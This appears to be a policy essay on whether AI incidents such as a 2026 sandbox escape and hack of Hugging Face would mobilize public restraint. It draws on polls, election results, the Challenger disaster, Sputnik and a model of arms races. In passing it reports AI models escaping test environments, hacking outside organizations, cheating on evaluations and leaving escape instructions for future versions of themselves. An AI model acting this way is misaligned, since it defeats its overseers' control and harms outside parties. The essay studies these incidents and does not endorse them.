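Just before the break-in, few voters considered AI a top issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between May 29 and June 3. It found that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, so only about 2% of voters both expected it and gave AI priority.

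People who didn't name AI may still have cared about it. They could name only two issues, so someone who cared a great deal about AI might still have chosen the cost of living and health care. Some may have thought their vote could do nothing about AI. But officials seeking reelection have little reason to fear voters who would always put two other issues first.

The result also shows how much the answers depend on wording. Only 27% thought extinction likely, but 62% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, and 73% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about survival. These answers are compatible, because a person can worry about a disaster without expecting it.

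The pattern was similar in Europe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. Concern about losing control of AI had stayed at around 60% in various polls, yet three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced mass mobilization.

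### Which messages people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested what might make Americans act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people on October 20 and 21, 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

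Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked fourth of six.

The researchers offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers contrast abstract warnings with the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT and whose parents sued OpenAI. Searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero for years, even after hundreds of experts signed a statement about extinction. Searches rose in late August 2025, when the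 press was reporting on suicides linked to AI.

Several of the test's authors work for organizations that want to mobilize the public about AI, and they published it as a preprint. It measured which messages people preferred, so it can't show how many would have signed a petition. It also ranked the themes only against one another, so the top theme might persuade very few people and the last could still persuade some. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

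The results leave open the possibility that a warning shot would mobilize the public, because the messages described an extinction that hadn't happened, and a real incident could supply the concrete example they lacked. The researchers attribute the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, to viewers' knowledge of Hiroshima and to many viewers' memories of the Second World War. By the same reasoning, an AI system that escaped control and killed identifiable people might mobilize the public far more than any argument about extinction. The incident involving the Hugging Face agents had no publicly known victim comparable to Adam Raine.

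### The midterm elections of November 2026

Americans voted about three and a half months after OpenAI's admission. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. It cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a report by the law firm Crowell & Moring, put the share who called them a "crucial or major factor" at 56%.

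This is the best evidence so far that AI had become an important issue in an election. But the 56% in November isn't comparable to the 6% in June, because the June poll made voters choose two issues, while the exit poll let them give the same weight to as many as they liked. Nearly nine in ten (about 89%) called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026). Since 56% said the same about AI and data centers, at least 45% must have said it about both, which is at least four in five of the voters who gave AI this much weight.

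The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Many people object to data centers for reasons that have nothing to do with rogue agents. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 65% of 1,000 adults opposed building them in their communities. When the researchers asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% nearby quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

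Opposition to data centers was just as high before the break-in. A Quinnipiac poll in March also found 65% opposed, with respondents mainly citing electricity costs, water use and noise. The two surveys came from different pollsters, so the exact match may be a coincidence, but they don't show that the events of July turned people against data centers. Voters approved nearly all of the year's ballot measures restricting data centers, but local objections could explain that result even if voters had no fear of losing control of AI.

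The Democratic victory has other obvious explanations. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes the vote as a referendum on President Trump, with voters unhappy about inflation, tariffs and the war with Iran. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) reports that in the AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 voters, most said inflation had caused their families at least moderate hardship, and about 6 in 10 of those under 30 said opposing Trump was one reason for their vote.

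The August survey's researchers argue that data centers nonetheless helped the Democrats. Among people who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats when the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, which makes it less likely that the link merely reflects Democrats' greater dislike of data centers. But turning against Trump may also have led some people to oppose data centers, because he had praised them loudly.

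Most Republicans also opposed having a new data center nearby but predominantly voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In the late September AP-NORC poll, before the vote, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party to handle AI, and only about half of Democrats thought their own party was better at handling it.

The break-in could have affected the election without changing many votes. It gave candidates a reason to talk about AI safety and a real event to cite. It may also have made some people who already disliked data centers more determined to vote. None of the published polls separates these effects from those of prices, jobs and the president, so any claim that the incident mobilized a particular share of voters would be a guess.

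Politicians' beliefs about why people voted as they did may matter more than the voters' actual reasons. If lawmakers think voters demanded action on AI, they have a reason to act even if most of those voters were thinking about electricity bills. The new members also brought their own views. William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat, centered his House campaign on opposing local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development. Some people who voted for him because of a construction project may have helped elect someone who wants much broader limits on AI.

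## Whether repeated incidents would come to seem normal

The break-in at Hugging Face had little visible effect on the polls, but one incident is a poor test if many more are coming. Some people who want restraint expect alarm to build with each incident. Others expect normalization, in which people come to see repeated incidents as ordinary and acceptable. This could happen to the public and to the engineers and managers who see the faults first.

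### How public attention fades

The best-known account of fading interest is *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, which argues that most important domestic problems in the United States go through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts and interest groups worry about the problem, even though it is often at its worst. Then dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel sure the country can soon solve it. In the third stage they learn how much a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of people, as smog comes from cars. Interest then declines because some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By then a newer problem is usually competing for their attention. In the last stage the issue regains attention only now and then.

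If Downs was right, supporters of restraint should try to act in the second stage, before voters have thought much about what they would lose if AI development slowed. The months after the Deepwater Horizon spill fit his account fairly well, since support for offshore drilling recovered most of its losses within a year.

Downs thought only some problems went through the cycle, most likely those that hurt a minority of people, came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and were no longer exciting. Escapes by AI agents clearly meet the first two conditions so far. But Downs expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than usual, partly because pollution threatened almost everybody and partly because people could blame a small group of rich and powerful villains. AI companies would be easy to blame in the same way, and many voters already think AI threatens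 their jobs.

Downs also pointed out that the agencies and programs created while people cared almost always survive after interest fades. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organization. In five policy areas, including defense and welfare, these changes were on average 66% more frequent after their peak decade than before it.

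The 66% is less reliable than it looks, because the paper's "1970s" runs to mid-1982 and its "1930s" starts in 1933. Annual changes to welfare organizations still roughly doubled after the 1960s, from about 1.0 to 2.0, but annual changes to transportation organizations fell from about 2.2 to 1.8. A new agency may also do little to restrain anyone. But an AI agency founded after one incident would probably still exist when the next one happened, with staff who had a reason to publicize it.

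Downs's cycle describes what happens after a shock, so it doesn't imply that repetition dulls alarm. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in Washington Monthly, says that after a dramatic event such as a shooting, journalists move on to fresher stories unless new events keep drawing them back. A second AI incident could therefore revive interest in the first. Repetition itself would dull alarm only if people learned from each incident not to worry about the next.

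### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a case in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and the design assumed the gas would never damage them.

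Engineers first found erosion on an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. They worked out a cause and concluded that the ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, with the second ring as a backup. When they found more erosion on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. In January 1985, after a cold-weather launch, they found soot that had blown past a main ring. On a flight that April, gas burned through a main ring in a different joint and also damaged the backup, but NASA continued to fly the shuttle.

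Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She argued that managers mostly followed the rules and accepted a little more damage as normal at each official review. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to their schedule. The night before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them. The engineers could not prove that cold was the problem, and their company had spent years certifying that the joint was safe to fly.

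Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, thought the reasoning behind the reviews was absurd. One O-ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

Vaughan's evidence concerns experts inside an organization. Hardly anyone outside had heard of O-rings before the disaster, so the case does not show that the public gets used to danger. The case is more relevant to whether AI companies would restrain themselves, because their staff see many failures that outsiders don't. Staff may already see it as normal when models cheat on tests. About a month before the Hugging Face break-in, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved, had cheated more often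 than any model it had tested before. OpenAI's staff then let their evaluation continue after a security tool flagged suspicious activity. They may have grown used to such behavior, or just misjudged one alert.

A disaster can interrupt normalization without ending it. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after *Challenger* and redesigned the joint. But over the following years the agency came to accept that pieces of insulating foam broke off during launch, and in 2003 damage from one piece destroyed *Columbia*, killing another seven people.

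Pressure can also stop people from reporting faults. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen, a business professor, on two decades of unmanned NASA flights. Staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency emphasized safety less. If AI companies behave the same way, the public will hear about fewer near misses just when competition makes near misses more likely.

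### "It held" and "it almost failed"

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments on why people fail to learn from near misses. In one, students, NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In another, participants operated a simulated Mars rover. They all saw the same information about the risk of failure, but those who also read about earlier near misses felt less anxious about that risk and made riskier choices.

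Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes a later study that found this effect in professional risk experts as well as the general public. Participants had to decide how much flood insurance to buy. In both groups, those who had escaped damage by chance chose less insurance than the others, and sometimes none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

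However, the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin tested this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), using decisions about evacuating a house, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

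Dillon writes in *Close encounters* that people feel vulnerable when they see harm or are reminded how close the disaster came. Without such a reminder, most people seem to choose the comfortable view. Dillon thinks near misses mainly change how bad people expect a disaster to be, rather than how likely they think it is. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, concludes from this research that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

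These experiments mostly asked people about their own precautions in invented situations, and real behavior can differ. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which then missed them. Dillon acknowledges that this false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that season. Supporting limits on AI companies is also a different kind of choice, because a voter can demand restraint without giving up an evening or paying a premium.

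### Whether a harmless first case is reassuring

The Hugging Face break-in has prompted both alarm and reassurance, sometimes from the same person. Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a post on an economics blog, calls it "a very serious breach" but also "error-correcting", because people detected the attack, contained it and made it public. The post objects that Hugging Face bore the consequences of OpenAI's experiment, and asks what would happen if a Chinese model broke out of a less secure laboratory.

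Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for the same blog, gave some grounds for reassurance in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026). He accepted that people might worry more because the break-in came sooner and was more dramatic than they expected. But he thought they were overlooking two reasons to worry less. A supposedly inferior Chinese model seemed to have performed well in defense, and nobody was harmed, as far as anyone could tell. He called the net effect indeterminate.

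The first of these reasons is weak, because the Chinese model only helped to analyze the attack afterwards. Scott Alexander disputed the second in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He argued that a mild cough is no comfort when it is the first symptom of cancer, because we already know that cancers grow. It also wouldn't have been reassuring if the first bomb at Pearl Harbor had hit an empty part of a ship. Before July, people could just about believe that AI systems would never hack anyone on their own. Now that some have, Alexander thinks we should judge the danger by what we know about hacking and AI's rapid improvement, rather than by the damage in one case.

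Cowen is right that a harmless incident is some evidence of safety, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often early incidents would be harmless even if the danger were great. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that escaped AI agents will become very dangerous. Suppose also that 80% of first incidents would be harmless in that case, because early systems are weak, and that all of them would be harmless otherwise. A harmless first incident then lowers the 50% only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1), or about 44%. If an incident this early were also twice as likely in the dangerous case, the estimate would instead rise to 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 1), or about 62%, and the person should end up more worried. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning makes Alexander's point the stronger one if he is right that early incidents would be mild in any case.

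### False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear false alarms are a good historical comparison because the stakes were enormous and nobody was hurt. On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, and its computers displayed a massive Soviet strike. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president, before officers established that satellites and radars had detected nothing. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused two more false alarms within days of each other, and bomber crews started their engines.

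The press soon reported all three. That October, a Senate report found that 147 false alarms over 18 months had been serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. NORAD moved its software testing away from the live system and added checks for errors in its messages. But the United States kept its missiles ready to launch at short notice, because officials could truthfully say that people and independent sensors had caught every mistake.

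The false alarms did not leave the public permanently indifferent, however. Two years later, in June 1982, as many as a million people marched in New York against the nuclear arms race. Campaigners cited the false alarms, but new missile programs and the Reagan administration's talk of fighting a nuclear war were probably more important.

The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983 would have been harder to describe as a case in which the safeguards worked. Satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, wasn't sure the warning was false, but he reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. The public learned about the incident only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, too late to affect the arms race of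 the 1980s. A near miss that an AI company kept secret would also fail to warn the public.

### The AI incidents that came before July

Even public AI incidents can go unnoticed. The Digital Spirits newsletter post *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (August 2026) discusses why the Hugging Face break-in alarmed officials when similar incidents earlier that year had not.

| Incident | What happened | Attention |
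|---|---|---|
| Mexican government agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records | Very little for its size |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model broke out of a test enclosure, then posted on public web pages without instructions | Details were deep in a 244-page document |
| JadePuffer, July 1, 2026 | The security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware attacker run by AI from start to finish | A few specialist outlets |
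| Anthropic's tests, late July 2026 | Anthropic found three cases in which its models had left their tests and hacked outside organizations | Broke through along with the Hugging Face break-in |

The ratings in the last column are the newsletter's impressions, not counts of articles or searches. The Mythos case is less alarming than it sounds, because testers had asked the model to try to escape and only the posting was unprompted.

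The Mexican attack was in some ways more serious than the one on Hugging Face. AI did about 75% of the work, and the stolen records included those of taxpayers and victims of domestic violence. The attacker also gained control of the infrastructure that ran the Jalisco state government's computer systems. In May the security company Dragos reported that Claude had also done most of the technical work in a break-in at the country's third-largest municipal water utility. Claude identified the equipment that controlled the water supply as a valuable target and planned a way in, although the attackers had not set out to reach it.

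The lack of reaction to these incidents is poor evidence of normalization, because people can't get used to something they have never heard about. GTG-1002 is a better test. According to Digital Spirits, it was on front pages in November 2025, was discussed alongside quantum and cloud computing at a sleepy congressional hearing, and was almost forgotten by the new year. That looks like Downs's cycle. But officials reacted more strongly in July, which suggests that the publicity hadn't also taught them to ignore AI hacking.

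Digital Spirits suggests that July was different partly because AI companies publicly said the incidents mattered, whereas lesser-known security firms had supplied most of the details about Mexico. This is plausible and, if true, means that companies have a lot of influence over which incidents become warning shots. But the Hugging Face break-in was also different because it had no human attacker and made a better story, so it is hard to tell how much the source of the news contributed.

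There is also some evidence that earlier incidents can strengthen the reaction to later ones. On August 3, soon after Anthropic's disclosure, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. They cited reports of earlier "red flags" inside the company, including an agent that had left future versions of itself instructions for escaping. That incident had drawn no public reaction when it occurred, but it became evidence of carelessness after something worse happened. Meta disclosed another hacking case on August 6.

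However, both letters went to OpenAI and neither to Anthropic. Digital Spirits suggests this was partly because Anthropic's incidents were less serious than OpenAI's, in which a model had exploited a previously unknown software flaw. If so, officials were responding mainly to the most serious incident rather than to the number of incidents.

People can also stop being shocked by AI incidents without becoming less concerned. Alexander writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky tends to respond to such incidents by saying he has imagined them too many times to be affected. Yudkowsky still wants AI development to stop. The public might likewise keep supporting restraint after incidents stopped surprising it, although it would probably put less pressure on officials.

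### What habituation would do to the odds

The effect of repetition matters a great deal to anyone counting on several chances. In the earlier illustration, each incident had a chance of about 17% of bringing restraint in time, and five independent incidents had about a 60% chance of at least one success. Suppose instead that each failed incident halves the chance of the next. Starting from the unrounded 16.8%, the chance of at least one success is

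1 − (0.832 × 0.916 × 0.958 × 0.979 × 0.989) ≈ 0.29,

or about 29%. The first incident supplies more than half of this. Even an endless series would bring the total only to about 30%, so someone who expected this much habituation would have little reason to wait for a sixth incident.

If each failure to mobilize the public instead raised the next incident's chance of doing so by a quarter, because people began to see a pattern, the chance that at least one of five incidents would succeed would be about 81%. We can't tell from the events of 2025 and 2026 which assumption is more accurate, because hardly anyone noticed several of the incidents and the others were of different kinds.

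Both calculations also assume that the incidents are equally serious. AI systems are becoming more capable, so later incidents may do much more damage. People who have grown used to hacked servers may still react strongly to deaths. Small oil spills had been routine for decades, but Americans still turned against offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill in the spring of 2010.

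## Whether the reaction would be restraint or a faster race

Americans who turned against offshore drilling in 2010 had an obvious remedy in less drilling. After an AI incident, people could be just as alarmed and demand more AI, either to defend against the next attack or to keep a rival country from getting ahead. Most of the hopeful case could still hold in this scenario, because the public would notice, care and push officials to act, but the officials would respond by spending money on AI.

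### Sputnik

The usual precedent is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on October 4, 1957. Experts expected it. The American and Soviet governments had both announced satellite plans by 1955, according to Launius's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, and Soviet scientists at a conference in Washington that week had hinted that a launch was close. But six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite, according to survey research that NASA published.

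Alarm over Sputnik took a few days to build. Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, told Popular Science that most people were excited rather than scared for the first two or three days. Gallup found that 60% of the people it questioned in Washington and Chicago expected the United States to make the next big advance in space, according to Natural History's *Fellow Traveler*. The satellite was a 183-pound ball that beeped, but politicians and editors argued that a country able to launch it could also drop a nuclear weapon on America. Within days, the launch had become a question of national survival. When the budget director said people would forget Sputnik in six months, the former diplomat Perle Mesta replied that they might all be dead by then.

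The alarm grew when the Soviet Union launched a 1,120-pound satellite with a dog on board on November 3, and again on December 6, when the rocket in the first American attempt rose about three feet and exploded in front of the press. Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments* dates the full alarm to this period, two months after the original shock.

President Eisenhower tried to calm the country, telling reporters that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air." He had good reasons. The United States was ahead in missiles, according to American Heritage, and his officials privately welcomed Sputnik because it set a precedent for flying satellites over other countries, which America wanted to do to spy on them. But many people thought his calm showed he was out of touch. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic Senate majority leader, began planning an investigation on the night of the launch and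 opened hearings on November 25.

By February 1958 Eisenhower had given in and asked his science advisers to design a space agency. He signed the law creating NASA on July 29, 298 days after Sputnik's launch. The Defense Department had by then set up an agency for advanced research, now called DARPA, and in September Eisenhower signed a law to pay for more teaching of science, mathematics and languages. By 1966 NASA was spending $5.9 billion a year, or 4.4% of the federal budget, according to the history magazine Distillations. Sputnik was not the only cause of this spending, since President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing only in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first person in orbit.

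The outcry in the American press also convinced the Soviets to go ahead with their second satellite, which added to the outcry, according to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*. Two rival countries could repeat this cycle after an AI incident, each treating the other's response as proof that it had to hurry.

As with the drug law of 1962, preparation influenced what happened next. The Army already had an unapproved satellite plan, and it put a satellite in orbit 84 days after its orders became public. NASA grew out of an aviation research agency founded in 1915. People who wanted more rockets had something to offer when people began paying attention, while the main advocate of moderation was a president who said there was nothing to worry about.

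But Sputnik was a rival's success, and it didn't suggest that satellites were dangerous to the country that built them. The closest AI equivalent would be a Chinese system that did something no American system could do. An American company losing control of its own agents is more like Three Mile Island, where the obvious lesson was that the owner should be more careful. The reaction therefore depends largely on whose system is involved, and an incident with a disputed cause could be described as either kind of event.

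### A model in which disaster does not deter

Some people expect a race to continue even if everyone draws the right lesson from an incident. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes this argument mathematically. He imagines two countries competing to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The payoffs depend on five quantities:

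- V is the value of AGI if it works safely.
- π is the chance that it works safely.
- S is the follower's share of the value.
- I is what the leader pays to deploy it.
- D is the loss that each country suffers in a catastrophe.

The average payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because an AI disaster would ruin the follower as well. To find the point at which a country doesn't care whether it leads or follows, we set the two payoffs equal. The catastrophe terms cancel, leaving

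(1 − 2S)πV = I, or V = I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

If AGI is worth more than this, each country would rather lead than follow, no matter how large D is.

Suppose the winner takes everything, so S is 0. Let V be 100, π be 80% and I be 10. The threshold is then 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5, far below the prize of 100. The table shows what happens as the catastrophe gets worse. Its last column, which isn't part of Tan's comparison, assumes that both countries get nothing if neither deploys.

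| Loss in a catastrophe (D) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading | Payoff if neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 70 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −330 | −400 | 70 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, deploying AGI is a terrible bet even for the winner, but being second is worse by 70 in both, so each country still wants to go first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows. If a warning shot convinced both governments that a catastrophe would cost 2,000 rather than 1,000, they would be more frightened but just as eager to go first.

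A warning shot could even speed up the race if each country trusted its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. In its view, leading then also lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth 100 if D, the harm from a catastrophe, is 1,000, and 200 if D is 2,000. The leaders of several AI companies have justified their work in roughly this way, saying that careful people should build AGI before careless ones do.

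### Where the model depends on its assumptions

The result holds only when a country compares leading with following, because D cancels in that comparison but not when the country compares leading with a world where nobody deploys. In the first row of the table, a country would deploy even if it knew that its rival would wait, since 50 is better than 0. In the second row, it would prefer to wait if its rival did too. This preference switches when D passes 350. A warning shot that raised both countries' estimate of D from 100 to 1,000 would therefore make them both want to call off the race rather than win it.

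In 2025, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American policy institute, similarly found that mutual restraint could be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AGI was greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they modeled the choice before a race begins, whereas he assumes the race is already under way and each side expects the other to keep going. They therefore disagree mostly about whether governments can trust each other. Tan is right that a greater fear of catastrophe won't help if neither government believes the other will stop, but it would give both a reason to sign an agreement if they could check that each was keeping it.

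Tan also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. If the follower's share were 45%, the threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to 125, above the prize of 100, and the advantage of leading would disappear. He suggests a treaty to share the gains from AGI, but a follower that expected to lose its sovereignty would seem to have little reason to trust the winner to share them. A less extreme technology would reduce the pressure to race even without a treaty. If several countries could have useful AGI within a year of one another, coming second would be disappointing but tolerable.

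Liability for the country or company that deploys an unsafe system would also break the symmetry, because only the leader would pay it. Tan calculates that the leader would have to post collateral worth twice D for its choice to match the one that is best for both countries together, and he admits this is impossible if D represents global ruin. In the example, though, an extra penalty of more than 350 for a catastrophe would remove the advantage of leading. No world authority could impose such a penalty on the United States or China, but either government could impose one on its own companies, so even a correct account of the race between countries would not show that domestic regulation is useless.

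His discussion of warning shots considers only what happens if governments raise their estimate of D. But an incident in which developers lose control of a system seems at least as likely to lower their estimate of π, the chance that AGI will be safe, and π does not cancel. If π fell from 80% to 50%, the advantage of leading in the example would fall from 70 to 40. It would vanish once π dropped below 10%, because AGI that the winner almost certainly can't control isn't worth racing for. Few governments have been that pessimistic, but Yudkowsky and Soares want them to be.

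Tan thinks a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments adopt liability or prize-sharing. So the model is a stronger argument about what the response has to contain than about whether the public's reaction matters.

### Gun laws after mass shootings

Legislatures provide better data than arms races on which direction a response takes, because American states experience similar shocks under different parties. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills introduced in the fifty states between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They compared how legislation changed in states that had just had a mass shooting with how it changed in other states over the same period. They counted only shootings in which at least four people died, at least three of them unrelated to the killer, and excluded those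 connected to gangs or other crime.

The comparison is useful because these shootings are close to random. Of the 32 economic, demographic and policy variables the researchers checked, only unemployment predicted where a shooting would occur. They also assigned imaginary shootings to states at random and confirmed that these had no effect.

A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Mass shootings caused only about 0.13% of gun deaths, but each of those deaths appeared to influence bills as much as about 125 ordinary gun homicides. That ratio is imprecise, and the victims differed in other ways, but it supports the idea that a sudden, visible event can get far more attention from legislators than a larger, more familiar harm.

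The laws that passed did not generally tighten gun control. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. In states that Democrats controlled, the number of laws did not change significantly in either direction. Supporters of looser laws saw the shootings as evidence for their position. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state allowed teachers to carry guns, and one Republican legislator said this "allows the good guys to stop the bad."

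The results on whether laws tightened or loosened restrictions are less certain. The researchers hired two people to read a summary of each law and judge its direction, and the two disagreed 48% of the time, so this analysis uses only 37% of the laws. The estimates for tightening are also too imprecise to rule out a real effect. Laws tightening gun control did increase under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people, but this finding rests on only 11 cases in which a state had such a shooting in a given year. The method also misses any response shared by the whole country, such as a federal law.

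The most useful lesson for AI is that attention gives more power to people who already hold office and know what they want. Gun-rights groups in this period had far more members than gun-control groups and were better organized. Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected this to change, because advocates of stricter laws had begun to organize and would have specific policies ready the next time the issue made news.

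The comparison is limited because most Republican voters already favored gun rights before any shooting, whereas most of them wanted stricter AI regulation in October 2026. A Republican legislature that loosened the rules after an AI disaster would go against many of its own voters. But the argument that defenders need better AI than attackers have clearly resembles the argument that good people need guns to stop bad people.

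### The calls for better defenses and for staying ahead of China

People made that argument within days of the Hugging Face break-in. Nvidia, which launched the alliance of more than 40 organizations for open defensive tools, makes the chips that run most advanced AI, so it gains whenever more organizations use AI. An alliance that large probably took more than a week to arrange, so the break-in was probably an occasion to carry out an existing plan, as Sputnik was for the Army's satellite.

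Defenses can improve without speeding up the race. A hospital becomes safer when it uses an existing model to find flaws in its software, and this doesn't require anyone to build a more capable model. The race speeds up if defenders conclude that they always need the newest model because attackers will soon have it. The same reasoning makes blaming misuse a poor way to encourage restraint, and here people applied it to an incident with no human attacker.

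The argument about China is older than the break-in. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and committed itself to American dominance of the technology. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the argument goes, the most powerful systems will belong to an authoritarian rival that may take less care with them. Tan cites a similar argument from 2024, that safety testing is a burden the United States can't accept while it competes with China. An accident at an American company doesn't refute the argument, because a supporter can reply that an accident in China would have been worse and that nobody would have heard about it.

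The argument is strongest against the United States stopping alone while a determined competitor is close behind. It is much weaker against an agreement binding both countries, or against safety rules that would delay American companies by a few weeks. The public also seems less committed to it than the White House is, judging by the September Reuters/Ipsos poll. The June export controls on Anthropic's models show that the administration accepted some restrictions despite believing in a race.

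Supporters of this view argued for it both before and after July. The break-in therefore did not dispel the idea of a race, but there is little sign that it started a new race. Nothing in 2026 yet resembles the jump in spending and the new agencies that can be traced to Sputnik.

### Votes on data centers

While the White House urged companies to build data centers faster, voters in dozens of towns tried to stop them through ballot measures. Published counts of these measures differ. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the most complete, lists 41 local measures that voters in ten states decided on November 3. Voters favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them.

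Lower numbers mostly come from incomplete results. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that 33 of 45 measures had passed, but that was early on the morning after the election, when six more were ahead and five places had reported no results. Counts also differ because some measures would have permitted data centers, so a no vote on those was a vote for restriction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* cites a tracker with 33 measures to limit data centers, all on course to pass, and 13 to permit them, of which 11 were on course to fail. That adds up to 44 results for restriction, the same number that Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) took from a consulting firm.

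The highest figure, 46 of 47, comes from the election website Ballotpedia and covers all of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*). The remaining differences between the counts are probably about which local questions qualify as data-center measures. In every count, the industry lost almost everywhere, and the exception is generally Harwood, a small town in North Dakota where voters rejected an extra review of large industrial projects.

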